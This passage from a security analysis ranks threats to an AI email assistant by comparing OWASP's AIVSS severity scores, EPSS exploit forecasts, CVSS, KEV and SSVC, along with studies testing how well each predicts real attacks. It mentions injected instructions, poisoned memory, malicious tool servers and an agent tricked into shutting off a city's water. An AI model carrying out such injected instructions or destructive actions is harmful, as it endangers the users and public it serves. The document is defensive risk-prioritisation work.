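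The 0.50 multiplier for unreported exploits is also hard to reconcile with OWASP's second reason. If AI can build an attack from a bare description, an attack that nobody has demonstrated may be demonstrated within days. In a test plan, the low multiplier also gives lower priority to attacks that nobody has tried, though testing those may reveal the most. If the team tests such an attack and succeeds, it has produced a proof of concept, and the attack's score rises.

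In practice, the multiplier may be the same for every attack. *Beyond the Mandate* scored 48 threats and used 0.97 for all of them. The example team would probably do the same, since researchers have demonstrated some version of most attack classes on its list. The team would then have to estimate separately which attacks are likely.

### Ten scores in two bands

OWASP scored one example for each of its ten risks, always assuming a proof of concept and no effective defences.

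| AIVSS risk | CVSS base score | Factor sum | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation | 9.4 Critical | 9.5 | 10.0 Critical |
| Tool Misuse | 9.4 Critical | 9.0 | 9.9 Critical |
| Supply Chain and Dependency Risk | 9.3 Critical | 6.5 | 9.7 Critical |
| Access Control Violation | 8.7 High | 8.0 | 9.7 Critical |
| Cascading Failures | 7.1 High | 8.0 | 9.4 Critical |
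| Identity Impersonation | 7.4 High | 7.5 | 9.3 Critical |
| Insecure Critical Systems Interaction | 6.9 Medium | 7.5 | 9.2 Critical |
| Memory and Context Manipulation | 5.8 Medium | 7.5 | 8.9 High |
| Untraceability | 5.3 Medium | 6.5 | 8.3 High |
| Goal and Instruction Manipulation | 2.1 Low | 6.5 | 7.1 High |

These scores vary too little to set an order. Seven of the ten risks are Critical and the other three are High. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so the ranking has only two levels. The underlying CVSS scores were more informative because they fell into all four bands.

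OWASP's adjustment hardly changes the order of findings in its own examples, although OWASP says it can "significantly reshuffle" that order. The adjustment separates two tied risks and reverses only one pair, cascading failures and identity impersonation, both of which are Critical.

Even the gap between the two groups is small, with memory manipulation scoring a tenth of a point below the Critical band. OWASP gave it 0 for identity, but a nearly identical attack got 0.5 in the earlier version. With 0.5 for identity, memory manipulation would score 9.1 and be rated Critical.

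The contributor survey described earlier does not settle the order either. It placed goal manipulation and insecure interaction with critical systems among the three worst risks, but the second of these ranks only seventh by score. OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal", but the respondents contributed to AIVSS, so they are not really external to it. The survey and the scores agree on little except that several of these risks are serious.

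The scores depend as much on the formula as on the examples chosen. The earlier version averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then applied the threat multiplier to the result. Under that formula, the examples for the first seven risks in OWASP's list scored between 5.7 and 8.7. In version 0.8, the same seven risks score between 8.9 and 10.0, with mostly unchanged base scores and somewhat higher factor sums.

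*Beyond the Mandate* used the averaging formula, and only 8 of its 48 threats reached the High band. Planted text that distorts a payment authorisation scored 7.2, with a factor sum of 6.5. An attack that reuses an old authorisation across several agents scored 6.7, with a base score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 5. With the same inputs, version 0.8 gives both attacks 9.4, though the second is slightly ahead before rounding. A team comparing its scores with published ones should therefore check that both come from the same version.

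The example team could borrow the base score of 8.3 for its injected instructions and OWASP's 9.3 for its compromised software package. With a factor sum of 7, the two rows would score 9.5 and 9.8. Both are Critical, so the team has no reason under AIVSS to test one before the other. OWASP is working on a version of SSVC, a decision-tree method, to help turn its severity bands into decisions.

### Why the scores cannot be averaged

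OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. They rank weaknesses by severity, but the step from 5.0 to 6.0 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores across findings. Suppose one agent has a weakness that scores 9.9 and four that score 4.0, while another has five that score 6.0. The averages are about 5.2 and 6.0, so the second agent looks worse, although only the first has a Critical weakness.

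The warning is sound, but it also raises a question about the AIVSS formula, which subtracts a CVSS score from 10, takes a percentage of the remainder, adds that to the score and multiplies the total. Those steps make sense only if the distances between scores are meaningful. CVSS has faced the same criticism, and Wunder and colleagues cite earlier work that found no empirical or theoretical justification for its formula. Users can still rely on the broad severity bands, but should be wary of any conclusion that depends on the decimal places.

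The same problem arises when a team multiplies a severity score by a likelihood and calls the result risk. In the earlier table of invented figures, the malicious add-on had an expected loss of $8,000 a year and the junk mail $3,000. If the team replaces the damage in dollars with severity scores, say 9.7 for the add-on and 5.0 for the junk mail, the add-on gets 0.02 × 0.4 × 9.7, or about 0.08, and the junk mail gets 12 × 0.5 × 5.0, or 30. The junk mail then appears almost 400 times as important. This happens because a successful add-on attack does 2,000 times as much damage in dollars as a successful junk mail attack, but its severity score is less than twice as high. The team needs a rough estimate of the damage in dollars for this calculation, even if it is uncertain by a factor of ten.

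### Where severity scores help

The main advantage of severity scoring is that it needs no history of attacks. The example team can score poisoned memory on the day the company gives the assistant a memory, before any criminal has tried to attack it. Forecasts based on past attacks have no data at that point.

Severity scoring also keeps rare disasters on the list of threats to test. The network that Hellsten and colleagues studied is a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid control system that attackers struck in 2015. An attack on this kind of equipment can leave a city without electricity, even if a forecast of what criminals will do next month would rate it unlikely. OWASP gives a similar example, in which malware on a technician's laptop feeds false readings to an agent that runs a water-treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water. That attack is severe enough to deserve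 a test even without an estimate of how often it happens.

The parts of a score can be more useful than the total. When a low base score becomes a high AIVSS score, as with goal manipulation, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's abilities before repairing the underlying flaw. For the example assistant, that could mean shortening its memory or having a person check payments. The individual answers also record what the team assumed about the attacker, so a colleague who disagrees can change a specific assumption.

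The assistant's own destructive mistake is the only one of the team's five rows still without a score. A CVSS score depends partly on where the attacker is and what access the attacker needs, and this row has no attacker. A score based on invented answers would mean nothing. The team is better off estimating the cost of lost customer orders directly, as in the earlier calculation that put this row at $4,000 a year.

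## Forecasting which flaws attackers will use

A severity score doesn't measure how likely anyone is to attempt an attack. For ordinary software, EPSS estimates that probability separately and publishes an update every day for each CVE, using data from hundreds of thousands of catalogued flaws and a worldwide network of sensors. Few agent flaws have been catalogued and few sensors detect attacks on agents, so EPSS forecasts help with only one of the example team's five rows.

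### What the probability means

An EPSS score of 5% means a 5% chance that sensors somewhere will record an attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, which describes version 3, counts an attempt even if it fails or the targeted computer doesn't have the flaw.

The score therefore reflects what attackers do around the world, and a particular company's risk can be very different. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that EPSS doesn't account for a company's defences or the damage an attack would do. FIRST's website has also described the score more loosely, as the probability that a flaw "will be exploited in the wild". A commentary from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, calls that wording "both misleading and wrong". The criticism is fair, because EPSS counts failed attempts and misses successful attacks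 that no sensor detects.

The example team can't put an EPSS score directly into the expected-loss formula, because the formula needs the number of attempts per year against the company itself. Even if attackers are almost certain to try a flaw somewhere this month, they may never try it against a program that outsiders can't reach.

### From signals to a score

EPSS is trained on records of past attacks. For version 3, four organisations supplied records from intrusion detectors and honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attackers. Between July 2016 and December 2022, their sensors produced 6.4 million observations, each a day on which someone attacked a particular CVE. The observations covered 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of all those published.

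The model then looks for signals that distinguish the attacked flaws from the rest. Version 3 has 1,477 of them:

| Kind of signal | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1,096 | Microsoft makes the product |
| Type of flaw | 188 | The program writes outside its own memory |
| Terms in the description | 147 | "Code execution" |
| References | 17 | How many web pages the CVE entry links to |
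| CVSS answers | 15 | The attacker needs no access rights |
| Security testing tools | 4 | A common scanner can detect the flaw |
| Published exploit code | 3 | Someone has posted a working attack on GitHub |
| Lists of notable flaws | 3 | The flaw is in the KEV catalogue |
| Social media | 3 | Mentions on Twitter in the past week |
| Age | 1 | Days since publication |

How much a kind of signal influences the forecast depends little on how many signals it includes. Published exploit code has the strongest effect of any kind, with only three signals, while the most influential single signal is the number of references. EPSS also accounts for severity by using the answers behind a CVSS score, but it weights each answer based on the attack data.

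The model is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether exploit code is public and whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and each path through the questions ends in a number. The first tree makes crude predictions, and the training program builds a second tree to correct its errors, repeating this for 65 rounds in version 3. Trees can capture combinations of signals. For example, public exploit code might matter a lot for a flaw that attackers can reach from the internet and very little for one that requires physical access.

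A forecast should also be calibrated, meaning that sensors should detect attacks on about 10% of the flaws that score 10%. The researchers checked this by training version 3 on data up to October 2022 and comparing its forecasts with the attacks of that December. Predicted and observed rates matched closely. Unlike the severity scores in the previous section, a calibrated EPSS probability can be multiplied by a sum of money to give a meaningful result.

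FIRST publishes the scores for free every day, along with a percentile that shows what share of CVEs score the same or lower. The percentile can make a small risk look large. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-6514 mcp-remote* (2025) gives an early score of only 0.28% for a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to tool servers, yet that score was at the 50th percentile.

Sensor reports are used to train the model, but according to FIRST they aren't an input to the daily scores. One reason is that the scores would otherwise reveal data that the suppliers sell. The other is that sensors can't confirm that no attack happened. If the model used recent attacks as a signal, it would give very low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack, including flaws that attackers were using unnoticed. FIRST therefore advises users who know that attackers are exploiting a flaw to rely on that knowledge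 instead of the score.

### Five versions

| Version | In use from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | 16 signals in a formula that fits in a spreadsheet |
| 2 | Early 2022 | 1,164 signals, decision trees and a 30-day forecast |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 signals and more sources of attack data |
| 4 | 2025 | Attack data from malware and from individual computers |
| 5 | June 2026 | Better calibration and better recognition of exploit code |

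Version 1 forecast whether attackers would use a flaw within a year of its publication. Its formula, from *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, is simple enough to work through by hand. It starts at −6.18 and adds a fixed amount for each signal. Take a Microsoft flaw that lets a remote attacker run code, with three references in its CVE entry:

*−6.18 + 2.44 (Microsoft) + 0.57 (code execution) + 0.23 (remote) + 1.40 (three references) = −1.54*

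This total is the logarithm of the odds, which converts to a probability of 18%. If someone publishes exploit code, the formula adds 1.50 and the probability rises to 49%. If the vendor isn't one of the seven in the formula, the same flaw has a probability of 2% without exploit code and 8% with it. Companies that make agent software would not have been among the seven, since the researchers chose the vendors from attacks recorded between 2016 and 2018.

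Users found a one-year forecast impractical because they plan their repairs month by month, so version 2 switched to forecasting the next 30 days. It also began to score old flaws. Cyentia Institute's *EPSS Version 2 Is Out* notes that attackers still use some flaws ten years after publication. Because the new model was larger, FIRST had to calculate all the scores centrally, from public CVE records. With the spreadsheet, a company could score a flaw that had no CVE. Since version 2 it can't, so it can't score any flaw in an in-house agent like the example assistant.

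By version 4 of EPSS, the sensors were recording attacks on about 12,000 CVEs a month, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 went live on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs.

A new version of the scoring model can change a flaw's score even if attackers do nothing new. On the day version 5 came out, mcp-remote's score rose from 12% to 47%. cvelogic's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), an automated risk page, attributed the rise to "growing attacker interest". The new model is more likely to have caused it, because recent attacks aren't an input to the daily scores and the scores of unrelated flaws also changed that day. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows another score rising from 0.04% to 0.71%. A company that repairs every flaw above a fixed score should reconsider that threshold whenever the version changes.

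### From 30 days to a year

The example team estimates losses per year, so it has to convert the 30-day score. If *p* is the chance of an attempt in 30 days, the chance of at least one in a year is:

*1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)*

A score *p* is the chance of an attempt within 30 days, and a year has about 12.2 such periods. If the periods are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^12.2. A score of 1% therefore becomes a yearly chance of 12%, 5% becomes 46% and 10% becomes 72%. Multiplying 5% by 12.2 would give 61%, which is too high because it counts a year with several attempts more than once.

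The formula assumes the risk stays constant, which is often wrong for a new flaw. It converts mcp-remote's early score of 0.28% to about 3% for the following year, but by November 2026 the one-month score had reached 77%. Risk can also change within hours. VentureBeat's *Claude Mythos exposed a hard truth* reports that attackers exploited a flaw in the programming tool Marimo less than ten hours after its maintainers announced the flaw.

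The formula also holds only if each month is independent of the last. Suppose 100 flaws each score 5%. If attackers picked five at random every month, they would try about 46 of them in a year. If they used the same five every month, they would try only five, though the monthly score of 5% would still be correct on average. Attackers tend to return to the same flaws. In December 2022 alone, sensors detected attacks on almost 8,000 CVEs, about two thirds of the total detected over six and a half years. EPSS gives many of these flaws high scores, which limits the error, but the yearly figure is probably still too high for many older flaws with moderate scores.

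*Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, a guide to EPSS scores, explains that the same rule combines the scores of several flaws. If the assistant's add-ons have three known flaws that each score 5%, the chance of an attempt on at least one of them in the next 30 days is 14%. This again assumes the attempts are independent, and the true figure is lower if attackers tend to try all three together.

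### KEV, LEV and SSVC

Three other methods cover things that EPSS leaves out: confirmed attacks, unrecorded past attacks, and what to do about a flaw.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have definitely used. The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains it and sets deadlines for federal agencies to repair each flaw. An entry is stronger evidence than any forecast, but the catalogue doesn't show when the attacks happened or how long they lasted. It also listed only 866 CVEs at the end of 2022.

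In 2025, NIST proposed a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that attackers have already exploited it. LEV could help CISA find flaws missing from the KEV catalogue, though any errors in the EPSS scores would carry over into LEV.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a recommended action instead of a number. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, describe CISA's version, a decision tree with four questions:

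- Is there no sign of exploitation, a public proof of concept, or an active attack?
- Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the flawed software?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- How much would it harm the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being?

The answers lead to one of four labels. "Track" and "Track*" mean the organisation can repair the flaw on its normal schedule, with closer monitoring for "Track*". "Attend" means a faster repair with supervisors' attention, and "Act" means a repair as soon as possible, with senior leaders involved. Unlike EPSS, SSVC takes damage into account. It also doesn't need a CVE number, so the example team could answer the four questions for any attack on its list.

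In *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (April 2026), the AI company Anthropic recommends that companies fix everything in the KEV catalogue immediately, and then every flaw above an EPSS threshold of their choice. Anthropic's reason is that this order would turn thousands of open CVEs into "a manageable queue". It expects AI to increase the number of reported flaws about tenfold within roughly two years, and to shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first working attack.

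Empirical Security's *Anthropic is right about EPSS* agrees with the advice but calls it only a first step. The company maintains EPSS and sells support for it, so it has an interest in promoting it. According to daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge*, some security leaders argue that EPSS relies on old data and is already obsolete because attackers can exploit a flaw within minutes.

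Anthropic's advice on flaws without a CVE is more useful to the example team. For a company's own code, Anthropic doesn't mention EPSS and suggests starting with whatever is most exposed, such as code that handles untrusted input or that outsiders can reach from the internet. The example assistant reads email from strangers, so injected instructions would rank near the top by this standard.

### Two flaws in agent software

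Some agent software has CVEs, and therefore EPSS scores. GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, has records for mcp-remote and for Langflow, a program for building agents. Help Net Security cited the mcp-remote flaw as an example of a flawed tool server.

| | mcp-remote (CVE-2025-6514) | Langflow (CVE-2025-3248) |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| EPSS score | 77.0% (5 November 2026) | 99.99% (29 October 2026) |
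| In the KEV catalogue | No | Since 5 May 2025 |
| CISA on exploitation | None (July 2025) | Active (August 2025) |
| CISA on automation | Not possible | Possible |

The two flaws are almost equally severe, but only Langflow's has a confirmed record of attacks. An attacker can exploit it over the internet without logging in. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue four weeks after it was published, and honeypots were still recording several connections a day in October 2026, according to GCVE.

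To exploit the mcp-remote flaw, an attacker sets up a malicious tool server and waits for a victim to connect to it. The server's reply then runs commands on the victim's computer. A honeypot that waits for incoming attacks would miss this, so the lack of a KEV entry is weaker evidence of safety for mcp-remote than it would be for Langflow.

CISA's verdict of "none" for mcp-remote is weak evidence too. The agency recorded it 24 minutes after the CVE was published, and GCVE still showed it sixteen months later, when the EPSS score had reached 77%. A team that uses SSVC should check the date of each verdict.

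A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the red team should spend hours on a flaw. Both programs have repaired versions, so if the example company uses either one, it should install the update. In the flawed tool server row, the team's testing hours are better spent on flaws that nobody has found yet. These have no CVE and no score, so the scores of known flaws offer only indirect evidence about them. The Langflow attacks show that criminals are interested in agent software and will attack what they can reach directly from the internet.

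### What a forecast needs

EPSS needs many similar items to compare, a stable identifier for each, sensors that detect attacks, and enough recorded attacks to learn from. The table shows how far the example team's rows meet the identifier and sensor requirements.

| Row | Does it get a CVE? | Who could see an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tool server | Often, if the add-on is public | Network sensors, if the server is open to the internet |
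| Injected instructions | Seldom | Someone who checks incoming text and the agent's actions |
| Poisoned memory | Seldom | Someone who also checks what the agent stores |
| Compromised software package | Often not | Whoever discovers the malicious version |
| The assistant's own destructive mistake | No | The company, from its own logs |

EPSS can forecast attacks on a new flaw because it draws on data about hundreds of thousands of others. The example team has only five rows, which differ in almost every respect, and no statistical model could learn from so few cases which features attract attackers. A model of individual injection attacks could have many more cases, but somebody would have to decide whether two differently worded emails are the same attack.

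**Identifiers.** When a sensor reports an attack, EPSS uses the CVE number to match it with everything else known about the flaw. Without one, nobody can reliably connect an attack on one company with a similar attack on another. Compromised packages are a partial exception because each has a name and a version number. Phoenix Security's *EPSS V4 is coming, prepared?* reports that LiteLLM, the package in the March 2026 attack described earlier, was later backdoored again, in version 1.107.0. That release had no CVE, so scanners that look for CVEs missed it. A malicious release is already an attack, so a forecast for compromised packages would also have to differ from EPSS and predict which package an attacker will take over next.

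Most of the sensors behind version 3 compare network traffic with known attack patterns. The researchers acknowledge that this makes attacks on internet-facing systems more likely to be detected, and misses any attack for which nobody has written a pattern. Such a sensor can't distinguish an email with hidden instructions from any other email, or the payment it causes from a normal payment.

For several common types of website flaw, sensors recognise the general type of attack but can't tell which individual flaw the attacker is using. The EPSS researchers therefore left those types out of version 1's signals to avoid bias. A detector for hidden instructions would probably have the same limitation, but the example team is ranking whole classes, so it only needs a count of attempts per class. If the company filtered its incoming email for hidden instructions and counted the attempts it caught,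 it would have a rough minimum for the number of attempts per year in its first row, since the filter would miss the best-disguised attacks.

Version 1 of the forecasting model worked with only 921 exploited flaws in its training data, alongside about 24,000 that sensors had not seen attackers use. Later versions learned from thousands of exploited flaws. Both groups are necessary because a model trained only on attempted or successful attacks could not learn which flaws attackers ignore. Reports of attacks on agents mostly describe cases where something went wrong, and nobody keeps a matching list of agents that attackers left alone.

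The company doesn't need to forecast attackers' behaviour to estimate how often the assistant makes destructive mistakes of its own. At the rate assumed in the earlier calculation, the company would wait five years on average for the first serious mistake. It could measure the real rate much faster by running extra cleanups on test mailboxes.

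## How well each score predicted real attacks

In most direct comparisons, EPSS has caught more of the flaws that attackers later exploited than CVSS has, for the same number of fixes. The size of its lead depends mostly on what the researchers counted as an attack. EPSS caught as many as 90% of the exploited flaws when the attack records came from network sensors, but less than half when they came from lists of confirmed attacks. Picking flaws with high CVSS scores usually worked better than picking at random, but often not by much.

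### Tests by the makers of EPSS

The developers of EPSS have published comparisons of three of its versions with CVSS. They first measure the coverage of a common rule, "repair everything with a CVSS score of 7 or higher". Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects. Then they count how many flaws they would have to select, starting from the highest EPSS score, to reach about the same coverage.

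| Version tested | Coverage of both rules | Flaws CVSS selects | Flaws EPSS selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (2019) | 63% | 2,773 | 1,091 |
| Version 3 (2023) | 82% | about 110,000 | just under 14,000 |
| Version 4 (2025) | about 75% | about 121,000 | about 14,300 |

For version 1, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* trained the model on older flaws and tested it on 6,550 newer ones, of which attackers exploited 276 within a year of publication. The CVSS rule caught 173 of these, and EPSS caught as many with 61% less work. EPSS had a larger advantage over the stricter rule "CVSS 9 or higher", which it matched by selecting 181 flaws instead of 813. But to match "CVSS 4 or higher", which caught 97% of the exploited flaws, it had to select 4,443 instead of 6,241, because some exploited flaws look so ordinary that any rule has to select most of the list to include them.

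The test of version 3 included all published flaws. The researchers froze the scores on 1 December 2022 and watched the sensors for the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* also compares the scores at equal effort. When each score was used to choose about 28,000 flaws to repair, or 15% of the total, CVSS covered 33.5% of the exploited flaws, EPSS version 2 covered 69.9%, and version 3 covered 90.4%.

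Empirical Security published the version 4 figures as percentages of about 239,000 flaws with CVSS scores. The CVSS rule selected 50.7% of them, or about 121,000, with an efficiency of 6%, so about 7,300 were attacked in the following 30 days. EPSS selected 6%, or about 14,300, with an efficiency of 47%, so about 6,700 were attacked. The percentages are rounded, so the two counts of attacked flaws may be closer. A company following the CVSS rule would have repaired about 114,000 flaws on which sensors detected no attacks that month, compared with about 7,600 under EPSS.

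The makers also measure the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible cut-off at once. It is roughly a rule's average efficiency as its coverage rises from low to high. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the share of flaws that attackers exploit. In December 2022, version 3 scored 0.779, version 2 scored 0.429 and version 1 scored 0.300. CVSS scored 0.051, and a random order would have scored around 0.04.

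Empirical Security reports a score of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4 on the same data from May 2026. Random guessing would have scored about 0.025. Version 3 was tested on attack data from a different year that did not include malware or detections on individual computers, so its higher score in 2022 does not mean that version 5 is worse.

The makers of EPSS ran all these tests themselves. More seriously, the same kinds of sensors supplied the attacks for both training and testing. EPSS was trained to predict which flaws those sensors tend to report, while CVSS was never designed to do that. The tests are good evidence that EPSS can forecast what the sensors will detect next month, but weaker evidence about attacks the sensors miss. The sensors also can't distinguish criminals from researchers probing for flaws, though the version 3 team believes that researchers cause only a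 small part of the activity.

### Whether a high CVSS score beats chance

In an older, independent study, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) tested how well a CVSS score predicts attacks. They used the case-control method that doctors had used to link smoking to lung cancer. Their cases were 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had recorded in real attacks. For comparison, they drew 400 random samples from the 49,599 flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database, matching each sample to the attacked flaws by the kinds of damage the flaws could do.

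In a typical sample, attackers had used 5.0% of the flaws that scored 6 or more and 1.4% of those that scored lower. The difference of about 3.5 percentage points was statistically significant but of little practical use. Repairing only the higher-scoring flaws would have raised a company's share of useful repairs from 4.2%, the rate for the whole sample, to 5.0%. Of the flaws that attackers had used, 92% scored 6 or more, but so did 76% of the flaws that nobody attacked.

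This design somewhat understates how well CVSS predicts attacks. Possible damage makes up a large part of the score, so matching the samples on damage leaves less for the score to explain. In the unmatched counts, Symantec had recorded attacks on about 8.7% of the flaws that scored 9 or more, compared with 2.6% of all flaws, so the high-scoring flaws were more than three times as likely to have a recorded attack as flaws overall. But over 90% of them had no recorded attack, and about half of the attacked flaws scored below 9.

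The result was weak partly because CVSS's rating for ease of attack hardly varied. Almost every flaw scored between 8 and 10, whether or not anyone had attacked it. Attackers also didn't simply choose the easiest flaws. Those of medium difficulty and high impact made up 32.5% of the attacked flaws but only 7.7% of the database. Allodi and Massacci suggest that attackers accept extra work when the reward is large enough. They studied version 2 of CVSS. Later versions use different criteria, but their advantage over chance was similarly small in the tests described above.

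Evidence of what attackers were doing was much more informative. Among flaws with published attack code, the gap between higher and lower CVSS scores grew to 10.5 points. Among flaws in black-market attack kits, it was 61.7 points, although only ten of those flaws had low scores. About three quarters of the flaws in the kits appeared in real attacks.

A single technical trait can also predict attacks better than the whole CVSS score. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, about 32,000 flaws (17% of the total) let an attacker run code. Repairing these alone would have covered 48% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit in December 2022. The CVSS rule that called for 28,000 repairs would have covered 33.5%.

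### Studies that count against EPSS

Koscinski and colleagues compared four scoring systems (CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's Exploitability Index) on 600 flaws that Microsoft announced between April and July 2024. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four.

The four systems measure different things, so that disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Ties also make the lists less precise. So many flaws had equal CVSS scores that the CVSS "top 20" contained 198 of them.

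Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in the KEV catalogue, so attackers had definitely used them. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of 7 or more, while EPSS gave nine a score below 10% and one a score above 70%, and had no score for the other three. But CVSS also gave more than half of all 600 flaws a score of at least 7, so a high score did little to single out the dangerous ones. The researchers took every EPSS score on 9 July 2024, the day Microsoft announced the last group of flaws, when EPSS had not yet scored 142 of the 600.

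In their larger test, they took all 1,226 flaws then in the KEV catalogue and looked up each one's EPSS score at the start of every month from May 2021 until CISA added the flaw.

| Highest EPSS score before CISA listed the flaw | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 102 | 8.3% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 142 | 11.6% |
| Below 0.5 | 707 | 57.7% |
| No score | 275 | 22.4% |

Fewer than 20% of the flaws reached an EPSS score of 0.5 in time. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on testing exploits automatically, cites studies by Parla and by Gordeychik that found the same pattern, with EPSS scores low or missing when flaws entered the catalogue.

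However, the result mostly concerns old versions of EPSS. The catalogue had 866 entries by the end of 2022, and version 3 started in March 2023. About 70% of the flaws in the test therefore entered the catalogue while version 1 or 2 was in use. Some of the 275 flaws without a score may have been old flaws that CISA listed before version 2 began to score them. Monthly snapshots can also miss a score that rose shortly before the listing.

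EPSS had another weak result in a study of combined rules, *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025). The study covered 28,377 flaws published between April 2022 and April 2023. Public reports from security companies showed that attackers had used 90 of them. The proposed rule first selects flaws that are in the KEV catalogue or have an EPSS score of at least 0.088, then drops those with a CVSS score below 7. The numbers of selected flaws below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

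| Rule | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws caught (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | 16,200 | 81 |
| EPSS 0.088 or higher | 900 | 44 |
| In the KEV catalogue | 105 | 78 |
| The combined rule | 850 | 77 |

Shimizu and Hashimoto's rule is 18 times as efficient as CVSS alone, as they emphasise, but the KEV catalogue alone caught one more exploited flaw with about an eighth of the work. The combination would have caught 85 of the 90 without its final CVSS step. That step removed eight, and the researchers think two of those may have deserved urgent repair.

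The KEV catalogue also had an unfair advantage. The researchers used the catalogue and the EPSS scores from the last day of the period, when many of the attacks had already happened. CISA adds a flaw after learning of an attack, often from the same kind of public report that put the flaw among the 90. The test shows that two records of known attacks largely agree, but it can't show how well any of these rules would have worked before the attacks.

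Hellsten and colleagues compared scores on a reconstructed Ukrainian power grid, but they had no record of later attacks. Of 592 distinct flaws in the network, 113 had a full set of scores. Their median EPSS score was 3%, and the highest was 99%. EPSS agreed only moderately with CVSS, but strongly with IronMiner, a score that Lockheed Martin built to predict which flaws are in the KEV catalogue. A company's choice of score would therefore change its repair list, but without attack records the study can't show which list is better. The EPSS version 3 researchers acknowledge that their sensors are poorly suited to detecting attacks on industrial equipment, so a low EPSS score may partly reflect where the sensors are.

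### An independent test with a fixed budget

*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) makes the fairest comparison so far. The researchers used archived data to reconstruct each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after the flaw was published, so neither score could benefit from later news. They then took the top 5% of flaws by each score, excluded those that CISA had already listed, and counted how many of the rest entered its KEV catalogue in the following 180 days.

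Each score selected 1,919 of the 38,368 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025. CISA later listed 40 of the 38,368. CVSS had selected 5 of those 40 and EPSS had selected 16, while a random selection of the same size would have included 2 on average. CISA later listed only 11 flaws from the first three months of 2026, of which CVSS had selected 4 and EPSS 3.

The CVSS results depend partly on how ties are broken. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8, and the list had room for only 1,678 of them. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places with the flaws published earliest. With the best possible choice among the tied flaws, CVSS would have caught 9, still far fewer than EPSS. In the 2026 group, it could have caught anywhere from 1 to 5, so its lead of one flaw means little.

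The CVSS result also depends on who did the scoring. Most of the scores came from software makers and other organisations, not from the National Vulnerability Database. When the researchers left out those scores, CVSS caught 1 flaw instead of 5 in the first group and none instead of 4 in the second.

The next table compares these results with the earlier ones in which both scores selected about the same number of flaws. A random selection would cover the same percentage of exploited flaws as it selects of all flaws.

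| Test | Share of flaws selected | CVSS coverage | EPSS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS makers, version 1 | about 12% | 25% | 49% |
| EPSS makers, version 3 | 15% | 34% | 90% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2025 flaws (version 4) | 5% | 13% (5 of 40) | 40% (16 of 40) |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, early 2026 flaws (version 4) | 5% | 36% (4 of 11) | 27% (3 of 11) |

EPSS leads clearly in three of the four tests, including an independent one, and the fourth is too small to matter much. Its coverage in the independent tests is far below 90%, though, and the two scores together missed more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed. Some of that gap comes from selecting 5% of flaws instead of 15%. But doubling the selection to 10% raised the number of flaws EPSS caught in the 2025 group only from 16 to 20, so most of the gap must have another cause.

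### What counts as exploited

The main cause is that the studies define "exploited" differently. The makers of EPSS count even failed attempts. CISA adds a flaw to its KEV catalogue only if there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it and a clear remedy. The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list, which includes the KEV catalogue and draws on other sources such as the Shadowserver Foundation's sensors. VulnCheck's list contained 4,599 flaws when *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) compared it with the KEV catalogue. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 2026* that VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws in 2025.

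| Attack record | What puts a flaw on it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| EPSS sensors | Any recorded attempt | About 12,000 flaws a month |
| VulnCheck's list | Evidence of exploitation from many sources | 884 new flaws in 2025 |
| KEV catalogue | Reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy | 1,226 flaws in the Koscinski study |
| Security companies' reports | A public account of an attack | 90 flaws in the Shimizu and Hashimoto study |

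The choice of attack record can reverse which method appears better. In the sensor data from December 2022, the KEV catalogue covered 5.9% of the exploited flaws, while EPSS with a cut-off of 0.088 covered 82%. Among the 90 flaws from security companies' reports, the catalogue covered 86.7% and EPSS covered 48.9% at the same cut-off.

Even with the less favourable record, EPSS caught almost half of the exploited flaws by selecting about 3% of all flaws. That is about 15 times as many as picking the same number at random would catch. The CVSS rule caught more, but it selected 57% of all flaws.

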